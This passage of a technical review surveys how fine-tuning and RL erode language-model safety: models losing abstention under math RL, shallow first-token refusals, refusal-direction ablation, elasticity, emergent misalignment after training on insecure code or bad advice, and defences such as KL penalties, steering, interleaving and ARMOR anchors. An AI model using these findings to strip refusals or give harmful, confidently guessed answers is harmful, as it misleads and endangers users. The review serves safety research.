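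### Admitting that a question has no answer

Later training can also make a model less likely to say when it can't answer a question. RL on mathematics seems to damage this behaviour much more than it damages refusal of harmful requests. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the RL algorithm from which DeepSeek developed GRPO, with a reference penalty of β = 0.001. They added to the questions an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

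They then tested the models on unanswerable questions. Some were mathematics problems missing a necessary fact, such as the length of a race, and others were factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Every model declined to answer fewer of them after RL. On UMWP, a human-labelled set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable problems before RL and 8% after. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined none of them after RL.

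This happened because every problem in the ordinary training set had an answer, so "I don't know" always earned 0 while a guess sometimes earned 1. No successful response abstained, so success and restraint were as far from independent as they could be, and the formula above gives a limit of zero for abstention on those problems. The model learned to always answer them, and it carried that habit over to problems where no answer was possible.

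The penalty was far too weak to prevent this. Suppose the starting model abstains in 30% of its attempts at a problem. A model that never abstains but keeps the other responses in the same proportions has a reverse KL of $-\log 0.7$, or 0.36 nats, from the starting model. At β = 0.001, this subtracts 0.00036 from the objective. If the guesses that replace the abstentions are right 1% of the time, they add 0.003 to the expected reward, about eight times as much.

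Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appears in both this study and the one by Cho and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison. After RL on mathematics with a weak penalty, its harmful answers rose by only about 2 points, while its abstentions on UMWP fell by almost three quarters. We'd expect this difference if RL mainly erodes the kinds of restraint that reduce reward during training. A model can abstain on any mathematics problem and loses reward each time it does, but it has no reason to refuse one as harmful, so training rarely penalises such refusals directly. The two teams used different algorithms and training problems, so other explanations are possible.

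Because the cause lies in the reward, changing the training problems can reverse the loss. Song and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some problems to make them unanswerable, then rewarded the model being trained for answering "I don't know" to those problems. The table compares ordinary RL with a run in which unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training problems. SelfAware is the set of unanswerable factual questions, and AMC 2023 is a competition whose problems all have answers.

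| Model | UMWP declined: ordinary RL | UMWP: with 10% unanswerable | SelfAware declined: ordinary RL | SelfAware: with 10% unanswerable | AMC 2023 accuracy: ordinary RL | AMC 2023: with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 15% | 12% |
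| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 57% | 47% |

Three of the models learned to decline most unanswerable problems, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up declining far more than its original 30%, so the training did more than preserve the old behaviour. The 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model learned to do this only when unanswerable problems made up 30% or more of the training set. Accuracy on AMC 2023 fell by 3 to 10 points. The drops on the other four mathematics tests were smaller, at most 5 points, and some scores didn't fall.

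Some of the lost accuracy may come from models that now decline problems they could have solved. The training data would encourage this somewhat, because when two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had rewritten, about 13% weren't properly unanswerable. The team also tested no factual questions that had answers, so a model that declined 99% of the unanswerable ones might also decline many ordinary ones it could answer correctly.

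## Why can safety behaviour weaken while skills remain?

In several SFT runs in the previous section, harmful answers became much more common while scores in science and mathematics hardly changed. Researchers have proposed reasons why refusals might be easier to lose than skills. Nearly all the experiments behind these explanations use SFT, so they are less informative about RL.

### Refusals may depend on the first few tokens

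In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. They argue that safety training mainly changes these opening tokens and leaves later ones much as they were after pretraining, which they call shallow safety alignment.

To test this, they took a harmful answer $y$ to each request $x$, written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards broken. At each position $k$, they gave the chat model and its base model the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of that answer, and measured how far apart their predictions for the next token were:

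$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. The chat models' behaviour matched this pattern. When researchers started the Llama chat model's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give harmful content 42% of the time. Conversely, starting the Llama base model's reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though that model had no safety training.

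A made-up example shows how little a model has to change to lose safety behaviour. Suppose a base model starts to comply with a harmful request 70% of the time, and safety training lowers this to 1% while every later token keeps its old probabilities. Safety training has then changed the model by a KL divergence of 1.14 nats, all at one position. If later training raises compliance to 50%, the reverse KL from the safe model is 1.61 nats, or about 0.005 nats per token in a 300-token response. A developer who monitors average divergence per token could easily miss this change.

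Ordinary safety training provides little signal for changing the later tokens of a response. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. In RL, a model that always opens with a refusal never writes the harmful continuations that the reward would penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that once a refusal has begun, the rest of it is predictable from the opening, so gradients at later positions are small whatever the training objective.

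This would explain why refusals can disappear so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 harmful examples, the share of its answers that were harmful rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the first tokens of its responses changed most. A skill such as algebra probably doesn't depend on the first tokens in the same way.

Two experiments also tested this explanation by changing how Llama was trained. The first fine-tuned it to summarise dialogues, with a constraint that mainly kept its predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. Harmful answers rose to only 3.2%, compared with 23.4% under ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the summaries were almost as good. The second trained the model on 256 examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer. That model lost less safety in later training on harmless data, but training on harmful data could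 still make it unsafe.

One result in the same paper suggests that shallow safety training isn't enough on its own to make a model lose its safety behaviour in later training. Gemma's safety training was also concentrated in the first tokens, but ordinary SFT on three harmless datasets raised its rate of harmful answers only from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%.

Qi and colleagues also applied the per-token measurement to the model they had trained on interrupted harmful answers, and found that its predictions for later tokens now differed much more from the base model's. Two papers from 2026 apply the same measurement to new safety methods. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train reasoning models to assess whether a request is harmful before answering. Averaged over a safety dataset, the divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response, while on general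 data it stayed low. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment followed by a decision token. The model's divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades.

These profiles show where safety training changed a model, but not how well the change would survive further training. A model that has learned to write a safety assessment will also differ from its base model on many tokens because it writes in a new format.

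### Refusal may depend on a few internal directions

As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activation. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) takes the difference between a chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and treats it as a direction $\hat r$ of length 1. Removing that direction from an activation $h$ means subtracting the part of $h$ that points along it:

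$$h' = h-(h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to comply when the direction was removed at every layer and token. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests.

Later work found a more complicated structure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons or because the model lacks an ability. The directions differ but share a common core, and steering along any of them produces a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) reviews two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing.

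If refusal depends on a few directions in the weights and skills depend on many, an unrelated update could affect refusal more than skills. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern using the Fisher information from the fourth section, which measures how sensitive outputs are to weight changes. On average, the most sensitive direction in a block of weights accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. After SFT on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, sensitivity in the last layer's output projection had risen 11-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions.

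However, skills also weakened in these runs. Harmful answers rose to between 60% and 86%, but the Llama models lost 14 to 16 points on MMLU. The Qwen models fit the explanation better because they lost only 3 to 5 points.

Guo and colleagues also tested a competing explanation, that safety is lost because a few training examples have gradients that directly oppose it. They selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. In one version of Llama, training on these still raised the rate of harmful answers to 54%, compared with 83% for random examples. When the examples were ranked differently, the least conflicting set did more damage than a random one in one of the three versions. Conflict can therefore make the loss of safety worse, but it isn't necessary for it.

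Zhu and colleagues looked for a direct link between reasoning and refusal in the Qwen models from the previous section. They computed a direction that separates correct from incorrect reasoning and another that separates refusal from compliance. The two directions pointed slightly away from each other in the middle and deep layers. Their cosine similarity had an average magnitude of about 0.13, where 0 means unrelated and 1 would mean exactly opposite. Improving reasoning would then push the model slightly away from refusal.

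In the 7-billion-parameter model, training moved activations away from refusal in every layer identified as important for safety. In the 3-billion-parameter model, some of those layers moved toward refusal and others away, with an average near zero, even though that model's harmful answers also doubled. A simple push along one direction can't account for both models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning may instead change which directions control refusal. If so, a direction computed before training would no longer be the right one to measure.

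### Pretraining may pull a model back

Pretraining uses vastly more text than safety training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that because of this difference, further training makes a model return toward its pretraining behaviour, a tendency the paper calls elasticity.

Their theorem treats a language model as a compressor, since predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically equivalent. Let $\mathcal D_1$ be the pretraining data and $\mathcal D_2$ the much smaller safety data. When a small third dataset is added, the model fits both a little worse, by amounts $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ that satisfy, up to constant factors,

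$$|\mathcal D_1|\,\Delta_1\;\approx\;|\mathcal D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining data and the safety data to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same force. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, further training worsens the model's fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Pretraining would then both preserve the model's abilities and work against its safety training.

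A serious limitation of the theorem is that it describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses only the new data. Experiments are needed to test whether the same pull exists when the model is trained on the datasets one after another.

In one test, the team saved three successive versions of a model during SFT. They trained earlier versions on text from later ones, and later versions on text from earlier ones. The loss was lower for later versions trained on earlier text in all 27 comparisons, which the team interprets as resistance to leaving the pretraining distribution. But some of the gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721), and the two losses were measured on different texts, so the earlier versions' text may have been easier to predict.

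In a second test, models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer but lost their safety faster, and the decline later levelled off. The early drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. This is better evidence, but unsafe examples teach unsafe behaviour directly, so the drop may not be a return to behaviour learned in pretraining.

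Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a similar rebound without referring to the amount of pretraining data. In the simplest case of their formula, where training on one token doesn't affect the scores of others, the rebound is

$$-\,s\sum_i p_i^2\;+\;(1-s)\sum_j q_j^2$$

Here $s$ is the probability of a safe response, $p_i$ is the probability of next token $i$ given that the response will be safe, and $q_j$ is the probability of next token $j$ given that it will be unsafe. A negative value pushes the model toward unsafe responses. The sums are large when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens.

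Suppose a model is safe 95% of the time and its unsafe replies have ten equally likely openings. If its refusals also have ten equally likely openings, the rebound is −0.09. If all its refusals open the same way, the rebound is −0.945, about ten times as strong. Llama's near-identical refusals would therefore make its safety behaviour especially easy to reverse. Refusals in the training data counteract the rebound, but a set of ordinary instructions and answers does little to counteract it.

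The two accounts differ on what happens to a model that has become strongly unsafe. Under the formula, it rebounds toward safety whether or not that brings it closer to its pretraining behaviour, while under elasticity it tends only to return toward its pretraining behaviour.

The content of the new data also matters more than the simple version of elasticity suggests. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) took 100 harmless Alpaca examples and rewrote each instruction in four ways that were increasingly likely to make the model refuse, while keeping the original harmless answer. The model refused 6% of the mildest rewrites and 88% of the strongest. The datasets were all the same size, but training on rewrites that provoked more refusals did more damage to safety on separate harmful requests. Training on the original 100 examples barely changed the harmfulness score, which went from 1.01 to 1.00.

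*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) offers one way to reconcile this with elasticity. It argues that the main triggers of the pull back are examples whose answers differ sharply from what the safe model would have written. Harmless answers to prompts the model would refuse are an extreme case.

### Emergent misalignment

Later training sometimes causes broad misbehaviour as well as weakening refusals. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for example by suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question. This spread from narrow harmful data to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment. Training on bad medical advice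 or risky financial advice also causes it.

Emergent misalignment is a different failure from a loss of refusals, so a developer who measures only refusals could miss it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice. It then gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but they saw no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that the misbehaviour spreads because a model learns to be harmful in general more easily than it learns to be harmful in one domain. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of the work, the general solution needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. A KL penalty toward the original model suppressed the general solution, but it appeared after a little further training without the penalty.

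A model with two weights, which is not from their paper, illustrates how this could happen. Suppose the log-odds of bad advice are $w_g+0.5\,w_m$ on medical questions and $w_g$ on everything else. Raising the medical log-odds by 1 requires increasing the medical weight $w_m$ by 2 or the general weight $w_g$ by only 1. A penalty that held $w_g$ fixed would force the model to learn the narrow solution, which changes only $w_m$. But the penalty doesn't make $w_g$ any harder to change once it is removed. Each further update on bad medical advice then raises $w_g$ twice as fast as $w_m$, so the misbehaviour spreads to other questions.

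This matters for any developer who uses a reference penalty in one stage of training and drops it in the next. But in the experiment, the data still rewarded harmful advice after the penalty ended, so the result doesn't show that harmless training would release the same behaviour.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning-rate schedule during training on risky financial advice. They found no run that fitted the training data equally well while behaving much better elsewhere. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues, although varying the schedule is a limited way to search for alternatives.

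Zhang and colleagues also compared the misaligned models with the pretrained model they came from. Both should do badly on the same questions if emergent misalignment is simply a return to pretraining. Across 1,414 everyday questions, the correlation between their harmlessness scores averaged 0.30, so the pretrained model's scores account for only about 9% of the variation in a misaligned model's scores. Pretraining seems to have some influence, but the new data matter as well.

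In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could partly predict where the misbehaviour would appear. Before training, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's activations. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after training. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure uses the best layer for each combination, which makes the relation look somewhat stronger than it would at a layer chosen in advance.

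There is also evidence against earlier claims that emergent misalignment always follows a shared internal direction or amounts to adopting an evil persona. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Rewriting the same content in a different format, such as turning advice into code, reduced misalignment by about half on average.

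Forgetting may still contribute, since training on harmless data can also cause mild emergent misalignment. But *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that, on synthetic tasks, misalignment spread more to tasks the aligned model had learned well. Simple forgetting would more likely affect poorly learned tasks first.

### Is the safety behaviour erased?

A model that no longer refuses may have lost what it learned in safety training, or it may have kept it in a form that harmful requests no longer trigger. Guo and colleagues argue that the model keeps what it learned. After SFT on 100 harmless examples had broken refusal, training on 10 safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0%. After SFT on 5,000 harmless examples, it took 50 safety examples.

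They also forced the damaged models to open with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version of Llama with extensive extra safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one with much less. Since the model learns nothing from the phrase, they conclude that the safety training must still be there. But the experiment by Qi and colleagues undermines this conclusion, because a refusal opening worked just as well on base models that had never had safety training. A model can learn from ordinary text to continue an apology with a refusal.

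The evidence from inside the models has a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations, and it could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy after reasoning SFT. A second classifier, which predicted whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. They describe this as a failure to act on recognised harm. But the ability to recognise harm may come from pretraining, so its survival doesn't show that safety training survived. The second classifier's failure doesn't mean refusals stopped either, since the models still gave harmful answers to only 20% to 25% of the requests. After training on long reasoning, the decision whether to refuse may come too late in the response for the classifier to detect.

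Guo and colleagues also copied the last layer's activation from the safe model into the damaged one at the start of its reply, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This result is less informative than it sounds because only a normalisation step and the output matrix follow the last layer, so copying its activation nearly copies the safe model's prediction.

Relearning speed is a better test. Huang and colleagues found that models relearn safety faster than they first learned it, in experiments on refusals, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of text. Their explanation is that earlier safety training changes which tokens the model would use in a safe response, and some of that change remains even when safe responses have become rare. This is the strongest evidence that later training doesn't fully erase safety behaviour.

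Fast recovery can also be an artefact of the data. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Just 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted further risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again. Other studies of recovery need the same control, particularly where the safety examples are all short refusals.

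### Where the explanations conflict

Shallow alignment and refusal directions are compatible, and may describe the same mechanism at different levels. Activations along a few directions could determine the first token, which then determines the rest of the reply. The rebound formula fits with both, since it predicts that uniform refusals are easy to reverse. The explanations disagree more clearly about the following cases:

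| Case | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the opening of a refusal | If only the first tokens changed, safety should return fully | Harmful answers fell to 2% in one Llama version but only to 35% in another |
| Harmless datasets of equal size | Simple elasticity predicts similar damage; conflict with the model's own refusals predicts different damage | Damage varied greatly with how often the model would have refused the prompts |
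| Misaligned models compared with the pretrained model | If training only undoes safety training, they should resemble each other closely | Weak correlation |
| Training on harmful data in one narrow domain | Loss of refusals predicts harm mainly on harmful requests; emergent misalignment predicts harm on innocent ones | Rao and colleagues found it mainly on innocent ones |

The explanations also make different predictions about RL without a reference penalty. Simple elasticity suggests that any long run should weaken safety. If the damage instead comes from teaching a model to answer prompts it would have refused, RL on mathematics should do little, because the model rarely refuses such problems. The small changes that Cho and colleagues measured after RL fit this second prediction better, but their Instruct models also learned little and were trained with a weak penalty. A fairer test would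 be a longer run at β = 0, measuring first-token divergence on harmful requests throughout.

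## Which explicit anchors protect a model, and what do they cost?

A developer who wants to preserve a model's refusals can add an explicit anchor to training, which is a term or constraint that keeps the model's outputs or internal activations close to those of an earlier model. The best-known anchor is the reference penalty, which several teams have recently redesigned or compared with alternatives. Most of their safety experiments use SFT, while most of their RL experiments measure only mathematics and general knowledge.

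### Five defences compared

Kaczér and colleagues compared five ways to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct with low-rank adapters. One of their four datasets pairs programming tasks with insecure code, and the others pair innocent legal, medical and security questions with subtly harmful advice. Each run trained for one pass over 5,400 examples.

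Two of the defences add a penalty to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\lambda\,\lVert h_\theta-h_0\rVert^2$$

The first is a KL penalty toward the starting model $\pi_0$, calculated on the training examples. The second, feature-space distance, penalises changes in the activations $h$, which the team took from every fifth layer at every token. The other three defences don't measure distance from an earlier model, so they are anchors only in a loose sense:

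- Preventive steering adds α times an "evil" vector to the activations at one layer during training. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations when it answers under an evil system prompt and under a helpful one. Since the vector already makes harmful answers likelier, training has less need to change the weights in that direction. The developer removes the vector afterwards.
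- Inoculation prompting does something similar in words. During training, the system prompt tells the model that it is an evil, malicious assistant.
- Interleaving mixes harmless instructions and answers into the training data. The team added 5% more examples this way, from a public dataset called WildGuardMix.

A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored answers for alignment and coherence. The team tested for general misalignment with eight open-ended questions, each asked in three formats, and used held-out questions from each dataset to test whether the model had learned the harmful behaviour in its training domain. They counted high misalignment in the training domain as a good result, because a defence that stops a model from learning to give bad medical advice may also block harmless specialised behaviour. The table averages the results over the four datasets.

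| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General misalignment | Incoherent answers | Misalignment in training domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| No defence | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty (λ = 0.1) | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Feature-space distance (λ = 1) | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventive steering (α = 5) | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
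| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty removed over 90% of the general misalignment and kept answers coherent, but it also blocked nearly half of what the model would have learned in its training domain. No value of λ separated the two effects well. Raising it from 0.03 to 0.1 cut general misalignment from 10.7% to under 2%, and misalignment in the training domain from 34% to about 19%. At λ = 0.3, little of either remained. The protection may also last only as long as the penalty, since general misalignment appeared soon after Soligo and colleagues removed theirs.

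Penalizing feature-space distance had almost no effect at any of the five values of λ, from 0.01 to 1. Even the largest value barely changed learning in the training domain, so the penalty was probably too weak to matter, and the experiment is little evidence of what a stronger one would do. Inoculation prompting worked much better on the 32-billion-parameter model, cutting general misalignment from 30.3% to 4.5%, but it also reduced learning in the training domain from 44.4% to 31.7%. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences between methods could be noise.

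### Why the KL penalty blocks some harmless learning

The team also trained models on harmless tasks. They designed one of these, OpSwap, to conflict with what the model already knew. In OpSwap, the model simplifies arithmetic expressions in which the symbols have new meanings. With + and × swapped, for instance, "4 + 2" equals 8. A second task was answering questions in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers. The last column below comes from a separate experiment. In it, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on grade-school mathematics and averaged three runs per method.

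| Accuracy (%) | OpSwap, normal symbols | OpSwap, + and × swapped | Faroese questions | Mathematics with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| No defence | 37.0 | 30.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 48.2 | 0.0 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Preventive steering | 36.8 | 34.9 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 35.9 | 34.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Interleaving, random examples | 35.9 | 28.5 | 40.9 | 91.3 |

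With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped symbols, and it also failed at two harder versions of the task. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the next token in a training example had probability $p_0$ under the starting model and has probability $p$ now. If the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the loss at that position is

$$-\log p+\lambda\left[p\log\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

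At λ = 0.1, a token that started at 10% can rise above 99.9% before the penalty outweighs the gain, while a token that started at one in a million stops at about 69%. If an answer contains five such unlikely tokens, the model writes all of them correctly only 15% of the time. The measured score was even lower, so this limit explains only part of the failure. Still, the penalty most restricts answers to which the starting model gave almost no probability. The Faroese answers are phrases copied from a passage, so the starting model probably gave them a reasonable probability even though its own answers never matched them exactly.

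In the GRPO experiment, a penalty of β = 0.1 lowered the score by three points, but β = 0.3 lowered it by twelve and β = 1 left the model worse than before training. Preventive steering lowered the score even more. It may have failed in RL because the model has to write its own answers while the evil vector distorts its activations, whereas in SFT the answers are fixed. The team measured only learning in these runs, so we don't know which of the defences would protect safety in RL.

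### Choosing harmless examples by perplexity gap

Interleaving did the least harm to learning, but answers became less coherent as more random examples were added. With 50% extra data, 26% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers were incoherent, compared with 18% without any defence. Kaczér and colleagues therefore looked for examples that would each help more. They reasoned that the most useful are those an aligned model predicts much more easily than a misaligned model does.

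Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token. For an instruction and answer $d$, let $L_{\mathrm{al}}(d)$ be the aligned model's average loss on the answer and $\bar L_{\mathrm{mis}}(d)$ the mean of the same loss over several deliberately misaligned models. The score is

$$s_d=\frac{\bar L_{\mathrm{mis}}(d)-L_{\mathrm{al}}(d)}{L_{\mathrm{al}}(d)+\epsilon}$$

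where ε is a small positive number that stops very short or predictable answers from dominating the ranking. Suppose two answers each have a loss 0.3 higher under the misaligned models. If the aligned model's loss is 0.5 on the first and 1.5 on the second, their scores are about 0.6 and 0.2, so the first ranks higher. To imitate an unfamiliar threat, the team never scored examples with a misaligned model that had been through the dataset under test. For the insecure-code runs, for example, the scoring models had learned only from bad legal, medical and security advice, and the method still worked.

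Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse. Training on these refusals made answers to ordinary questions less coherent, so the team removed any answer whose first ten words included one such as "sorry" or "cannot". With this filter, adding 50% extra data left incoherence at 13%.

Selection helped less in the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters. With 5% extra data, its general misalignment rate was 4.5% with selected examples and 5.2% with random ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the filter for refusals, the rate with selected examples was 11.3%. Selection had a clearer advantage over random examples with 50% extra data, where the rates were 0.3% and 1.0%. Preventive steering reached 0.6% in this model, but it blocked most of the learning in the training domain.

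In another variant, the team mixed in new answers that the starting model wrote to randomly chosen prompts. In the larger model, this reduced misalignment about as much as random examples did, but only 1.8% of answers were incoherent, compared with 7.4% for random examples. This fits earlier evidence that training on unfamiliar text does more damage than training on text close to the model's own.

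Kaczér and colleagues conclude that interleaving selected examples is the best method overall. That is reasonable for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and can't predict what they will teach them. Scoring the examples adds an estimated 0.7 GPU-hours to 100 fine-tuning runs that take about 80 GPU-hours in total. But the questions that test for general misalignment contain no harmful requests, and the filter removes refusals from the added data, so the method could prevent emergent misalignment while leaving refusals unprotected.

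### Correct answers from an earlier model

In RL, training can also damage the skill it is meant to improve. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the DAPO recipe, which has no reference penalty. The reward on the training problems kept rising, but the score on AIME 2024 peaked at step 140 and then fell. They went back to the step-140 checkpoint and continued training with a reverse KL penalty toward it. A penalty weight (β) of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 only delayed the decline. With β at 1, the score held steady but stopped improving. A penalty toward the original base model made performance deteriorate quickly.

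The results were similar with a second KL estimator that has the correct gradient, so the faulty gradient described in the second section doesn't explain them. Huang and colleagues attribute them to the asymmetry of KL described in the first section, since reverse KL hardly penalises a model when it stops giving valid answers that the reference gives.

Suppose the reference model solves a problem in two valid ways, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. As the trained model's probability of using the second way falls toward zero, reverse KL never exceeds 0.51 nats, while forward KL grows without limit. When that probability is one in a million, forward KL is already 4.9 nats. At β = 0.1, the reverse KL penalty for dropping the second way entirely lowers the objective by only 0.05.

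Reverse KL is therefore a weak defence against the loss, but it doesn't cause it. If both ways earn the same reward, the formula in the first section still gives an optimum of 0.6 and 0.4. The penalty favours keeping the second way, but so slightly that sampling noise or a small difference in reward can outweigh it. In the team's measurements, raising β reduced reverse KL sharply and forward KL much more slowly, which is consistent with this account. But they measured divergence, not the range of methods in the solutions, so the claim that the model lost valid ways of reasoning remains an interpretation.

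ARMOR replaces the penalty with examples. For each problem, the reference model generates four answers, and training adds one correct answer, the anchor, to the current model's group of answers. If none of the four is correct, training skips the problem. The anchor gets full reward, so its advantage is positive and the update makes it more likely. The reference model therefore keeps supplying ways of answering that the current model has almost stopped sampling.

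The method also changes the ratio used for clipping. Instead of comparing the current policy with the one that sampled the batch, it compares mixtures of each with the reference:

$$\rho^{\mathrm{mix}}=\frac{\alpha\,\pi_\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\alpha\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

Solving for the point at which a token with a positive advantage reaches the clipping limit gives

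$$\pi_\theta=(1+\varepsilon)\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}+\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

Suppose a token's probability has fallen to 0.01, but the reference gives it 0.4. With DAPO's upper limit of 0.28 and α at 0.9375, the token's probability can rise to about 0.020 in one batch, compared with 0.0128 under ordinary clipping. Tokens with a negative advantage also get extra room to fall, which lets the model correct the reference's mistakes.

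The table shows scores at the best point before the decline and after further training with ARMOR. QAE is an RL variant that calculates advantages differently.

| Model and first stage of RL | Mathematics, average of three tests | GPQA (science) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6 → 45.8 | 38.3 → 42.5 | 43.9 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1 → 44.8 | 40.8 → 39.0 | 43.3 → 42.2 |
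| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.6 → 54.3 | 49.9 → 56.3 | 65.6 → 68.9 |

Mathematics improved in all three cases, and general abilities improved in two. Huang and colleagues suggest that the small losses with QAE arise because it gives an advantage of zero to about 80% of samples, which can include the anchors. In a further test on the first model, anchors alone prevented the decline but led to a lower peak, while the mixed ratio alone raised the peak but performance then collapsed, so the correct answers seem to provide the stability.

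The team didn't try a forward KL penalty, which would have tested their explanation most directly. They also trained only on mathematics and ran no safety tests. Their anchor wouldn't hold a model near its original safety behaviour, because it is a recent RL checkpoint that they replaced during some runs.

### A penalty only on mastered prompts

A prompt gives GRPO no training signal when every sampled answer is correct, so nothing in the objective stops updates for other prompts from making the model less accurate on it. In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) call these mastered prompts and add a penalty that applies only to them. They first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with 16 answers per prompt. Mastered prompts eventually made up about a quarter of each batch. After the next training step, average accuracy on the mastered prompts had fallen to about 95%.

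The team interprets this fall as forgetting, but an unchanged model would show some of it too. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 44% chance of getting all 16 answers right, but would average only 95% on a second set. The team could have measured how much of the fall is real by sampling the same model twice, but they didn't.

Their penalty starts from the change in each token's log-probability since the previous update, $d=\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, and charges nothing for small changes:

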